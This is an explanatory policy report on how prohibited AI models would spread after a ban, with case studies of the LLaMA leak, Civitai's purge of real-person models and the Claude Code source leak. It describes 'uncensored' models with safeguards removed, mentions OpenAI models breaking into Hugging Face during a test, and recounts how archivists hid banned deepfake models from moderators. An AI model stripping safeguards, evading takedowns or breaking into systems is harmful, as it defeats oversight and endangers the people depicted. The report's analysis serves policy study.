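# Underground distribution networks for prohibited AI models

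## What would be banned, and what is banned already

An underground distribution network for AI models consists of the people who would keep sharing, selling and running models after a ban, and the channels they would use. No large network like this exists today, because no government has imposed a broad ban. But developers have published many models for anyone to download, and if a government later banned some of them, copies would already be on private disks in many countries. Forecasts of what would follow have to rely on comparisons with AI models withdrawn by their developers, leaked source code, pirated films and software, and online drug markets. How well each comparison fits depends on what the law forbids, and "banning a model" can mean several different things.

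### What a model consists of

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer produces them by training the model. Software feeds the model text or images, measures how far its output is from the right answer, adjusts every number slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The developer then saves the weights in one or more files.

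To use the weights, a person loads them into ordinary software that computes an answer from the user's input. This software is small compared with the weights, freely available, and able to run hundreds of different models. Banning it would also affect lawful models, so proposals concentrate on weights.

Training a model is expensive, but copying its weights takes only disk space and a file transfer. The copy is exact, and the person who hands it over still has the original. Unlike a drug buyer, who uses up the purchase, someone who downloads a set of weights can supply everyone else, without any of the skill or money that went into making them. Running the model requires a computer with enough memory and a suitable chip, which is far less than training needs but more than many people own.

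Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on where the weights are. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains the distinction between closed and open-weight models, which is central to the American debate. The company behind a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, keeps the weights on its own servers and answers users' requests from there, so it can switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download and cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

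People who download weights also change them. A quantized copy stores each number less precisely. Using four bits instead of sixteen, for example, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size but somewhat reduces the model's quality. Fine-tuning continues the training briefly on a small set of new examples, which produces a variant with different behavior or skills at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Sometimes people publish only a small file of the changes from fine-tuning, which others apply to the original weights.

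A law that banned a list of specific files would go out of date within days. Computers identify a known file by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, and quantizing or fine-tuning a model produces a new file with a different fingerprint. Legislators therefore need a definition that also covers derivatives. They could define a banned model by its name and ancestry, its size, its measured ability, or the purpose someone adapted it for, and these definitions would produce bans of very different breadth.

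### Publishing, hosting, possessing, running

A ban on publishing a model applies to developers, and also to redistributors if the law defines "publishing" broadly. It stops new official releases, but people who already have a copy may keep and run it, and so may companies that have built products on it. This is the easiest ban to enforce because only a few organisations can train a leading model, and regulators can locate all of them.

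A hosting ban would apply to hubs such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and to cloud storage companies. It would remove prohibited models from the places where most people would look first. Private copies and local inference would stay lawful. File sharing between individuals is harder to address because every seeder in a BitTorrent swarm is a small-scale host. The drafters must either limit the ban to companies, which would exempt the swarm, or turn a great many ordinary users into offenders.

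Banning possession goes much further, because anyone who already has the file and does nothing commits an offence on the day the ban begins, unless the law gives them time to delete it. Using the model through a provider abroad stays lawful unless the law separately forbids it. The police can seldom find a breach without searching a device, so such a ban would probably work by deterring people and by adding charges in investigations that began for other reasons.

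A ban on running a model still lets archives and researchers store the weights. Outsiders can't easily see what a home computer is running, but a company's staff, customers, auditors and cloud provider may all know which model a product uses. So I expect a ban on running to remove prohibited models from commerce fairly quickly but to have much less effect on hobbyists.

### The British offences

The closest thing to a ban on models in current law is a pair of narrow British offences concerning image generators. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, creates both.

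Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. "Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Model weights and small files of fine-tuning changes are information in electronic form, and a website that runs the model for visitors is a service. The offence therefore covers publishing or possessing such a model, and many ways of running one.

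The government gave its reasons for the offence in a May 2026 factsheet on the Act. The images were already illegal however someone produced them, but models fine-tuned to produce them were not, and offenders were selling such models to each other. The offence will apply throughout the United Kingdom. The government says the offence is not aimed at AI developers whose models others misuse. Parliament has in effect banned the fine-tuned models, while the general models they derive from remain lawful.

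A test based on what someone made or adapted a file for deals well with derivatives, because giving the file a new name or fingerprint doesn't change that purpose. The test would help much less if a government wanted to prohibit a model for its general ability. An attacker and the company under attack can use the same weights to find flaws in software, and the file has no built-in purpose for a court to examine.

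Under section 72, it is also a defence to possession to prove that the model arrived unrequested and was not kept for an unreasonable time, or that the holder neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. There are separate defences for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, and ministers can authorise other organisations to hold such models for testing. An internet company is not liable for merely carrying the data. If it stores the file for a user, it is not liable so long as it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly once it did. The same rule applies to a hub that hosts models, and this section does not require the hub to search for prohibited ones.

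Section 99 makes it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for creating fake intimate images of real people. A court asks whether a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. A defendant who took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the depicted person's consent has a defence. The section does not cover possession, so someone who downloaded such a tool before the section began and only keeps it does not breach it.

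Section 99 has been in force since 29 June 2026, and in October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on applying it. The official text of 28 July 2026 marks section 72 as prospective, meaning that Parliament had passed it but it had not yet taken effect. Under the Act's commencement rule, ministers set the start dates by regulation, and they have been bringing the Act into force in stages.

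A separate offence of possessing certain pornographic images took effect on 6 November 2026. The law firm PCB Byrne advises in *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) that it applies to anyone who still has the material, whenever they obtained it. Section 72 also makes no exception for older copies, so the same reading probably applies there. British law can therefore make it an offence to keep a file that was lawful to download. Neither section has been in force long enough to show whether people delete such files.

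The British case applies only partly to a ban on a capable general model. Almost nobody will publicly defend the models that section 72 covers, and no business depends on them. A capable general model would have many lawful users with reasons to object to a ban.

### The American argument over Chinese models

The United States has come closer than Britain to debating a ban of that larger kind. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. The bill attracted attention because downloading weights from a Chinese developer could count as importing them, and because it used the penalties in export-control law, which include up to twenty years in prison. Congress has not passed it. The bill covered import but not possession,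 so people could apparently have used the 180 days to download models and then kept them.

The question returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored close to the best American systems on several rankings. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, then accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model), and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not export listed goods without a licence. A designation would have hurt Moonshot's supply of chips, but it would not by itself have made it a crime for an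 American to keep a copy of Kimi K3.

Uren argued against an outright ban, using an example from the same month. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A ban on running Chinese models would have ruled this out. Uren still accepted much of the case for control, because people can quickly strip the safeguards from open weights, and he expected both the US and Chinese governments to end unrestricted releases.

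Most of the industry publicly opposed restrictions. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, many large technology companies backed an open letter opposing regulation of open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. Most of the backers have a commercial interest in open models; Microsoft and Google, for instance, sell access to them. The Decoder also relayed New York Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, and that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. I would not treat the letter as good evidence of how its signers would respond to a ban.

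In August the administration left open models out of its new safety framework, under which companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. This exempts open models from a voluntary test but does not rule out banning any of them. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials told American companies about the exemption at a closed meeting on 4 August; The Standard's *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing* credits Bloomberg with the story. CNN confirmed it through people familiar with the matter, added that the exclusion holds "at least for now", and got no reply from the White House. These reports rely on unnamed sources, not a published document.

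Since then Washington has moved towards discouraging the use of Chinese models. A bill reported in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). By mid-October no Chinese open-weight company had been put on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter and a weaker source than the others here. Reuters reported in November that officials were considering requiring companies that use Chinese AI to disclose it on their websites (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). One such company is Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

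Two days after that story appeared, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of the use is hard to track. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and removing it took years and billions of dollars. The comparison is fair about dependence, but it understates how hard removing banned models would be, because carriers know where their antennas are, while nobody has an inventory of downloaded weights.

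### One country or many

If only one country bans a model, the developer can keep publishing it abroad and foreign hubs can keep hosting it. People in the banning country then need only a way to reach a lawful source, which gives them genuine files, documentation and new versions, rather than a full underground network. A treaty joined by most of the important countries would remove that source, and only then would the underground have to find, store, check and improve models by itself. Nearly all the evidence comes from national bans, so it is a better guide to how people get around one country's ban than to how an underground would work under a treaty.

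Countries can also restrict supply without an international agreement. In October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft covers the weights and source code of some models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. To be covered, a model must also have at least 2 trillion parameters (the newspaper's example is Kimi K3) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences, so the effect might be small. But if Beijing refused licences for the largest models while Washington restricted their use, the main lawful source of new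 ones would disappear, while existing ones would still be widely available.

The most detailed treaty proposal leaves existing models largely alone. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. People would keep access to today's applications. The design relies on chips being physical objects made in a few factories, which weights are not. Under such a treaty the prohibited models would mainly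 be new ones trained in secret, and older copies would matter mostly because people could use them for forbidden research. A stricter treaty could ban existing weights too, but it would then have to control the copies people already hold, which MIRI's draft mostly avoids.

### Futility or friction

People disagree about how much a ban on existing models could achieve. Those who consider it futile argue that some copies would survive any ban and even one could be duplicated a million times, so the law would inconvenience only the people who obey it.

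Its classic statement is about music and films. In 2002 Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, who all worked at Microsoft, published "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution". By "darknet" they meant every network and technology that people use to share digital content, not only the anonymity networks that now go by the name. They reasoned from three assumptions:

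- Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed object in a form that they can copy.
- Users will copy an object if they can and if it interests them.
- High-bandwidth channels connect the users.

They concluded from these that copy protection would not stop file sharing in the long run, and that sellers would have to compete with it on convenience and price.

Open-weight models satisfy the assumption about copyable form better than films did, because developers publish them without copy protection that someone must first break. Weights are bigger than films, but connections are far faster than in 2002. The assumption about users is the weak point, both in whether they can use a copy and in whether they want one. In 2002 any home computer could play a copied song, whereas a large model may need hardware that most people lack. A prohibited model is also interesting only to the extent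 that it does something lawful models do not. If lawful models are better and cheaper, many people who could get a prohibited copy will not bother.

Supporters of the friction argument claim that a ban would greatly reduce use even if copies survive. They argue that each extra step (finding the file, checking that it is genuine, obtaining the hardware, accepting a legal risk, managing without updates) puts off some users, and that businesses leave first because they have the most to lose.

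The two arguments therefore differ mainly over how many people go on using the files, and very little over whether the files survive. Continued use can be measured in the cases of withdrawn models and piracy. The arguments also tend to rest on different purposes for the ban. If the government wants to keep a dangerous model from one capable group, the ban fails once that group has a single good copy, even if casual use falls by 95 per cent. The same fall would achieve most of what a government wanted if its aim was to reduce widespread misuse or dependence on a foreign supplier.

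## How many copies exist when a ban begins

Whether any good copy of a prohibited model survives depends first on how many copies exist when the ban begins. Nobody has counted them, so the nearest substitute is the public download counts on Hugging Face, the main hub for open-weight models, which several research teams have studied since 2025. Those counts run into the billions, but the number of copies people hold is probably at least a hundred times smaller.

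### What the download counters show

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models. Its regional figures add up to 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, of which 1.15 billion were of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. Elsewhere the report gives a total of over 3 billion, but the lower figure is the more cautious basis for an estimate. Alibaba's Qwen family led with 942.1 million downloads, and Meta's Llama family had 476.0 million. The regional total a year earlier was 339 million, so a ban in March 2025 would have come after about a sixth as many downloads as one in March 2026.

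Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights), account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Large models still have high download counts. By late May 2026 the counter stood at 24.8 million for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, compared with 152.4 million for the most popular 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

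*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, based on the company's internal logs and counting each user at most once a day. The total covers 851,000 models, including many that handle images or speech, so it can't be compared directly with Lambert and Brand's.

### Why a download is not a copy

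According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts a download whenever a computer requests a particular file, by default a small configuration file stored beside the weights. It does not check whether anyone received the weights. A request for information about the file also counts, even though it transfers none of the contents, so a program can add to the total by checking whether its copy is up to date. For GGUF, a file format popular on home computers, the hub counts every file separately, so someone who fetches a repository (a project's folder on the hub) with ten quantized copies of one model adds ten downloads.

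The public figures also include repeat downloads by the same user, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Many of these repeats are automatic. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automated tests kept downloading an old 125-million-parameter model that hardly anyone used. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, have added tens of millions of requests to the hub. A company that starts a new cloud server every morning may download the same model each time and delete it at night.

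People also delete what they download. According to Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Someone who has switched to a newer model has little reason to keep the old one, especially if it is large.

Download counts can also understate the number of copies. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and then copy it to all its machines, and that cloud providers store popular models for their customers. People also download models from other hubs, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. These extra copies matter less for an underground network than one might expect from their number, because companies hold most of them and would face pressure to delete them.

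No study has measured what share of downloads remain on disk as separate copies. If the share is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the 2.04 billion downloads left about 2 million to 20 million copies. That range is a guess, though not an absurd one for a hub with 13 million registered users. A better estimate would require a survey of users' disks.

### How size decides who keeps what

The space that a model takes up follows from a simple formula:

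bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The formula divides by 8 because a byte has eight bits. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, it gives 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB).

| Parameters | At 4 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 140 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2,000 GB |

Real quantized copies are usually a little larger than the formula predicts, because most formats keep some of the numbers at higher precision. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) surveyed thousands of modified models and found that the most common model size was 8.1 billion parameters and the most common repository size was 15.8 GB. That is close to the 16.2 GB the formula predicts for 8.1 billion parameters at 16 bits.

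Download counts can far exceed the number of stored copies. DeepSeek released R1 at 8 bits per weight, so each copy takes up about 671 GB. If each of its 24.8 million downloads were a stored copy, those copies would fill more than 16 million one-terabyte disks.

A 4 GB file fits on a phone or a cheap memory stick, and its owner may forget about it. Sokhansanj notes that models downloaded from Hugging Face remain in a cache on the user's device, so on the first day of a possession ban many people would hold a small prohibited model without having decided to keep it. A 35 GB file is about the size of a large video game, and enthusiasts keep it on purpose and notice it when the disk fills up. A 500 GB model takes up half of a one-terabyte laptop disk. Its most likely holders are companies that use it, cloud providers, universities and a few deliberate archivists.

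Longpre and colleagues found that the average downloaded model had 20.8 billion parameters in 2025, but the median had only 406 million, because a minority of users with powerful machines raise the average. So the underground would start with many copies of small models and comparatively few of the largest, which are the ones a government would most want to remove. Organisations hold many of those large-model copies, and they have records, lawyers and something to lose by breaking a ban. But storing a very large model is much cheaper than running it, so an archivist with one external disk can keep a model that they have no machine to run.

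### The uncensored models

The closest thing today to a widely circulated prohibited model is an "uncensored" model, one whose developer's safeguards somebody has deliberately removed. These models show how volunteers copy and repackage models that the original developers would rather not see, but they can't show how people behave under a ban, because most are lawful and openly available on Hugging Face.

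The fullest account is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026). The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted these and rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges of several models and 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

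An "original" here is a repository whose publisher altered the model to stop it refusing requests. A repackaged copy is a model that someone else altered, converted to a more convenient format, usually a quantized one for home computers. The study counted 8,164 repackaged copies and 3,471 originals, which gives its headline figure of 2.4 copies per original. The number of copies varies widely between originals. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine each. Without that producer the average falls to 1.9, and many originals may have no copies.

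The people who alter models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 per cent of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61 per cent) published only one model. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. The largest takes requests from the public and has automated part of the work. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, of which only 364 were in the study's count. A ban would probably make an account like that stop repackaging prohibited models at once, since they are such a small part of its output.

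Sokhansanj found similar concentration a few months earlier. His search, which ended on 9 September 2025, found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. One ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million at the time. Five accounts had 60.6 per cent of the downloads, and the account with the most repositories also leads 10a Labs' list. Quantized copies made up 47.5 per cent of the repositories but only 10.1 per cent of downloads, so many privately held copies may be at full precision, which is better for further fine-tuning. The difference between his total and 10a Labs' does not measure growth, because the searches used different terms. His included "roleplay", which also matches some models that had not been uncensored.

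10a Labs relied on one pass by an AI classifier and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. It counted repositories, but different repositories may hold the same weights. It also left out private repositories, ModelScope, and files that people share directly, the channels an underground network would be most likely to use.

### Would the copies outlast the hub?

10a Labs conclude that these models persist "regardless of upstream removal". This is reasonable for the case they have in mind, where a producer deletes a model or the hub takes down the producer's page, because repackaged copies remain available under other accounts.

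All 8,164 copies were on Hugging Face when the researchers counted them, so a government with authority over the company could enforce a ban by ordering it to remove every one. The researchers found thousands of them with a few dozen keywords and an off-the-shelf classifier. Publishers could rename their files to escape such a search, but ordinary users would then have trouble finding them too.

After the study's data collection, the second-largest redistributor's profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face, including 936 repackaged copies, or 11 per cent of those the study had counted. 10a Labs write that these models still exist as copies elsewhere, but they do not measure how many do.

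The study also mentions Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, which has its own online library. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using uncensored models, 43 per cent mention Ollama. A second library protects a model if Hugging Face alone decides to remove it, but gives much less protection from a law, which can apply to both companies. If both removed the models, their continued availability would depend on private copies.

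### The chance that at least one copy survives

Suppose that N people each hold a private copy, and that each copy has the same chance, s, of surviving the ban. The chance that any particular copy disappears is 1 − s. If the holders act independently, the chance that all the copies disappear is that number multiplied by itself N times, and so:

chance that at least one survives = 1 − (1 − s)^N

If s = 1 per cent, 99 holders in every 100 delete or lose the file. The chance that at least one copy survives is then 99.996 per cent with 1,000 copies, 95 per cent with about 300, and 39.5 per cent with 50.

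Copies of a popular model would survive a ban. If 0.1 per cent of the counted downloads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama are separate copies, there are about 152,000, and a 1 per cent survival rate leaves about 1,500. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, 15 copies remain. Obscure models have far fewer copies, as Hugging Face reports that about half the models on its hub have fewer than 200 total downloads each. If 1 per cent of those downloads are lasting copies, there are fewer than two per model, and a purge of the hub would probably destroy most of these models permanently. The losses would include many specialised, fine-tuned variants, although anyone with the original model and the training data could make something similar.

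The formula assumes that copies survive independently, which is badly wrong for copies in the same place. A single order can make a hub delete a thousand copies at once. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the hub refuses, the chance that any survive there is 1 per cent, however many it holds. Once the hub has deleted its copies, a model with 950 there and 50 on private disks has a 39.5 per cent chance of survival, which is what the formula gives for 50 copies. Private holders are not fully independent either, because they hear the same news about the first prosecution and delete old models in the same month, when a better one comes out.

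Differences between holders raise the chance that at least one copy survives. If 50 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of keeping their copy, that chance is 39.5 per cent. If 49 of them are certain to delete their copies and the last is an archivist with an even chance of keeping hers, the average survival rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance that a copy survives rises to 50 per cent. A few stubborn people can therefore matter more than thousands of casual downloaders, and download counts don't distinguish between them.

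A surviving copy is also of no use to anyone else unless its owner is willing to share it and other people can find it. If one in ten surviving holders would share, only 0.1 per cent of the original copies both survive and become available. With 1,000 original copies, the chance that at least one survives is 99.996 per cent, but the chance that at least one also becomes available is 63 per cent. If only one person is sharing and is nervous about it, they may soon stop. The calculation also leaves out speed, trust and the new copies that sharing would create.

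The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that open-weight releases are irreversible because nobody can recall the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes the risks as spreading irreversibly after release, and recommends work on tools for tracing harmful models in circulation. Widely downloaded models have too many copies for even a government to count on destroying them all. However, an irreversible release does not guarantee that everyone will always be able to get the model, and the release of a little-used model may turn out to be reversible in practice.

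### What would add to the stock later

People would use any notice period before a ban, like the 180 days in Senator Hawley's bill, to download more copies of models. These late copies would probably survive at a higher rate than the old ones, because the people who make them intend to keep them.

After a national ban, the largest source of new copies would be foreign releases, which would continue unless the countries they come from joined the ban. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026 alone, more than twice the combined figure for the next eight major developers.

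Holders would also make new variants from the models they already had. 10a Labs found that producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before a tool released in late 2025 automated the work, and about 338 a month after. Such variants do not replace new and more capable models from large developers.

Leaks and theft could also supply prohibited models, though less predictably. Someone with legitimate access could pass the weights on, or an intruder could copy them from the developer's servers. Either could bring in a model that nobody had ever published, which makes leaks and theft more important under a treaty than under a national ban. Each begins with a single copy, so early action has a better chance of containing the model than if thousands of people already held it. Only some thefts would add to the underground supply, because a government that stole a leading model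 would gain most by keeping it secret, and a criminal group might prefer to sell access.

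## What happened when models and code were withdrawn

In three well-documented cases since 2023, a company tried to remove AI files that the public had already copied. Meta tried to contain the weights of its LLaMA language models in 2023, the image-model site Civitai deleted tens of thousands of models of real people in 2025, and Anthropic tried to recall the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in 2026. Some version of the material stayed available each time. But these cases made the news partly because removal failed, and other companies may have withdrawn little-known models completely, so we can't infer from these cases how often withdrawals fail.

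### LLaMA, 2023

According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered LLaMA on 24 February 2023 to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-profits who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. LLaMA was a set of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the whole set is about 236 GB and the smallest model 14 GB. Approved researchers received complete copies, so any of them could pass one on.

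A week later, on Friday 3 March, a link to a torrent of the weights appeared on the forum 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers instead of a central site. The torrent spread quickly, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported, and LLaMA became the most capable language model that anyone could download. Someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the project.

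Meta responded to the leak of its language model with copyright notices. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets a rights holder ask a website to take down material a user has posted, without a court first examining the claim. The website risks liability if it doesn't act promptly. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta told Vice that it stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers.

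In the one notice that is public, which a contractor sent to GitHub on 20 March, Meta (2023) named a single repository and claimed that all or most of its forks (other users' copies of it) infringed too. Because the repository and its forks numbered more than 100, GitHub applied the notice to all of them and disabled 403. They probably contained a download tool rather than the model weights, since the original repository's name suggests a tool and GitHub rejects files as large as the weights in ordinary repositories. The takedown therefore removed a convenient way to get LLaMA, but the torrent had already been circulating for 17 days and GitHub had no control over it.

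Those 403 repositories are almost the only thing anyone counted. In June, three months after the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), still had to ask Meta how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to track LLaMA's spread, and which takedown notices it had sent.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. The same objection applies to any ban that works by making a model harder to get, because it mostly deters people who would have done little harm. LLaMA was not hard enough to get to deter many casual users. By June, as the senators noted, people were using it to automate their conversations on Tinder.

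In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses, and it later released further versions. People who wanted a Llama model could now get a better one lawfully, so Meta had little reason to keep chasing the old copies and largely lost interest. The case therefore covers only a few months of fairly light enforcement, and it can't show whether enough people would have kept sharing the torrent through years of prosecutions.

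### Civitai, 2025

Civitai is a site where people share image-generation models. Many are small files of fine-tuning changes that users add to a general model such as Stable Diffusion, for instance to make it draw a particular actress. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on the site tagged "Celebrity" at the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. The researchers inferred from descriptions and tags that the makers of many models intended them for sexual images.

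In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, under pressure from its payment processors and citing new laws in the United States and Europe. When the site announced the policy, before its effects could be observed, 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of AI images of real people, "at least temporarily".

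Earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would have to change, some users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord. The work sped up after the site announced the ban and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Members downloaded models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, some using a program that transferred them in batches. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were there, and that hundreds of people in the Discord channel were still looking for more.

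Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, whose data 404 Media used, found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the archive had saved about 10 per cent of them by July. The Zurich figure is a better denominator than the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues counted, which would put the share at 15 per cent. Their count ended in December 2024, when users were adding almost 2,400 such models a month, and another five months at that rate would bring the total to about 46,000, close to the Zurich figure.

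In the data from Hawkins and colleagues, the 100 most popular models made up 0.3 per cent of the total but had almost 10 per cent of the downloads. If the archivists saved popular models first, the tenth of models in the archive could account for much more than a tenth of the former demand, but nobody has checked this.

It is also unclear how many of these models were already on Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues found only 197 there in December 2024, but they counted variants of just two model families and left out those with few downloads. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found one that had been there for almost five months by July, so somebody uploaded it well before the ban.

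Finding a re-uploaded model took more effort than browsing Civitai. The archivists gave the models bland names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not bring them up. Users needed an index that the archivists had built on a separate website. This hid the models from moderators and from anyone who had never heard of the index. If the index disappeared, the files would remain but few people could find them.

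More than a week after 404 Media's story, the models were still on Hugging Face, and the company told Transformer that people should report anything that broke its rules. Transformer sent it a list of models. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed only some of them, and it had not banned the accounts responsible, including one whose profile mentioned the archive.

Stronger enforcement would have been fairly easy. Hugging Face could have removed much of the archive by closing the handful of accounts that had uploaded it. It could also have searched for exact copies, because the Zurich researchers' list included the fingerprint of each deleted file. The archivists' index accepted the same fingerprints, which suggests that most of the files were unchanged. The 5,000 models survived mainly because Hugging Face tolerated them, and anything the archivists did to make removal harder had little effect.

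At the time, neither the United States nor Britain had expressly banned distributing such tools, as Transformer pointed out. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act is now in force, so a British archivist who uploaded the sexual models would take a much greater risk than in 2025.

The Civitai files were also unusually easy to save and to replace. If they averaged 200 megabytes each, which is a guess, all 5,000 would fit on a one-terabyte disk. The same disk holds only two 4-bit copies of a model with a trillion parameters. According to guides and model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues found, a person could make one of these files from 20 photographs in about 15 minutes with a good home graphics card. A volunteer group would find it much harder to archive a collection of the largest language models, and could not recreate a model it lost.

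Nobody has published how often people downloaded the re-uploaded models, or whether people made fewer fake images after the ban, so the prediction of a major blow could still be right even though thousands of the files survived. Civitai had put the models, their preview pictures and a large audience in one place, and many of its casual users may never have followed the files to Hugging Face.

### Claude Code, 2026

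Claude Code is a program that runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's closed models. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update that accidentally included a 60-megabyte file from which anyone could reconstruct the program's source code. The leak contained about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), a Bloomberg report. A post on X linking to the code drew more than 30 million views. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said nobody had broken into its systems. The leak did not include model weights, so this case is evidence only about code.

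People put copies on GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and sent GitHub a DMCA notice, which GitHub handled as it had handled Meta's in 2023. Because the network of forks contained more than 100 repositories and Anthropic claimed that most of them infringed, GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 1 April.

The takedowns went much too far, and some developers lost forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, which contained none of the leaked code. One had only edited a short instruction file. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not intended this. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the company narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks. Those 97 repositories were about 1.2 per cent of the number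 GitHub had disabled.

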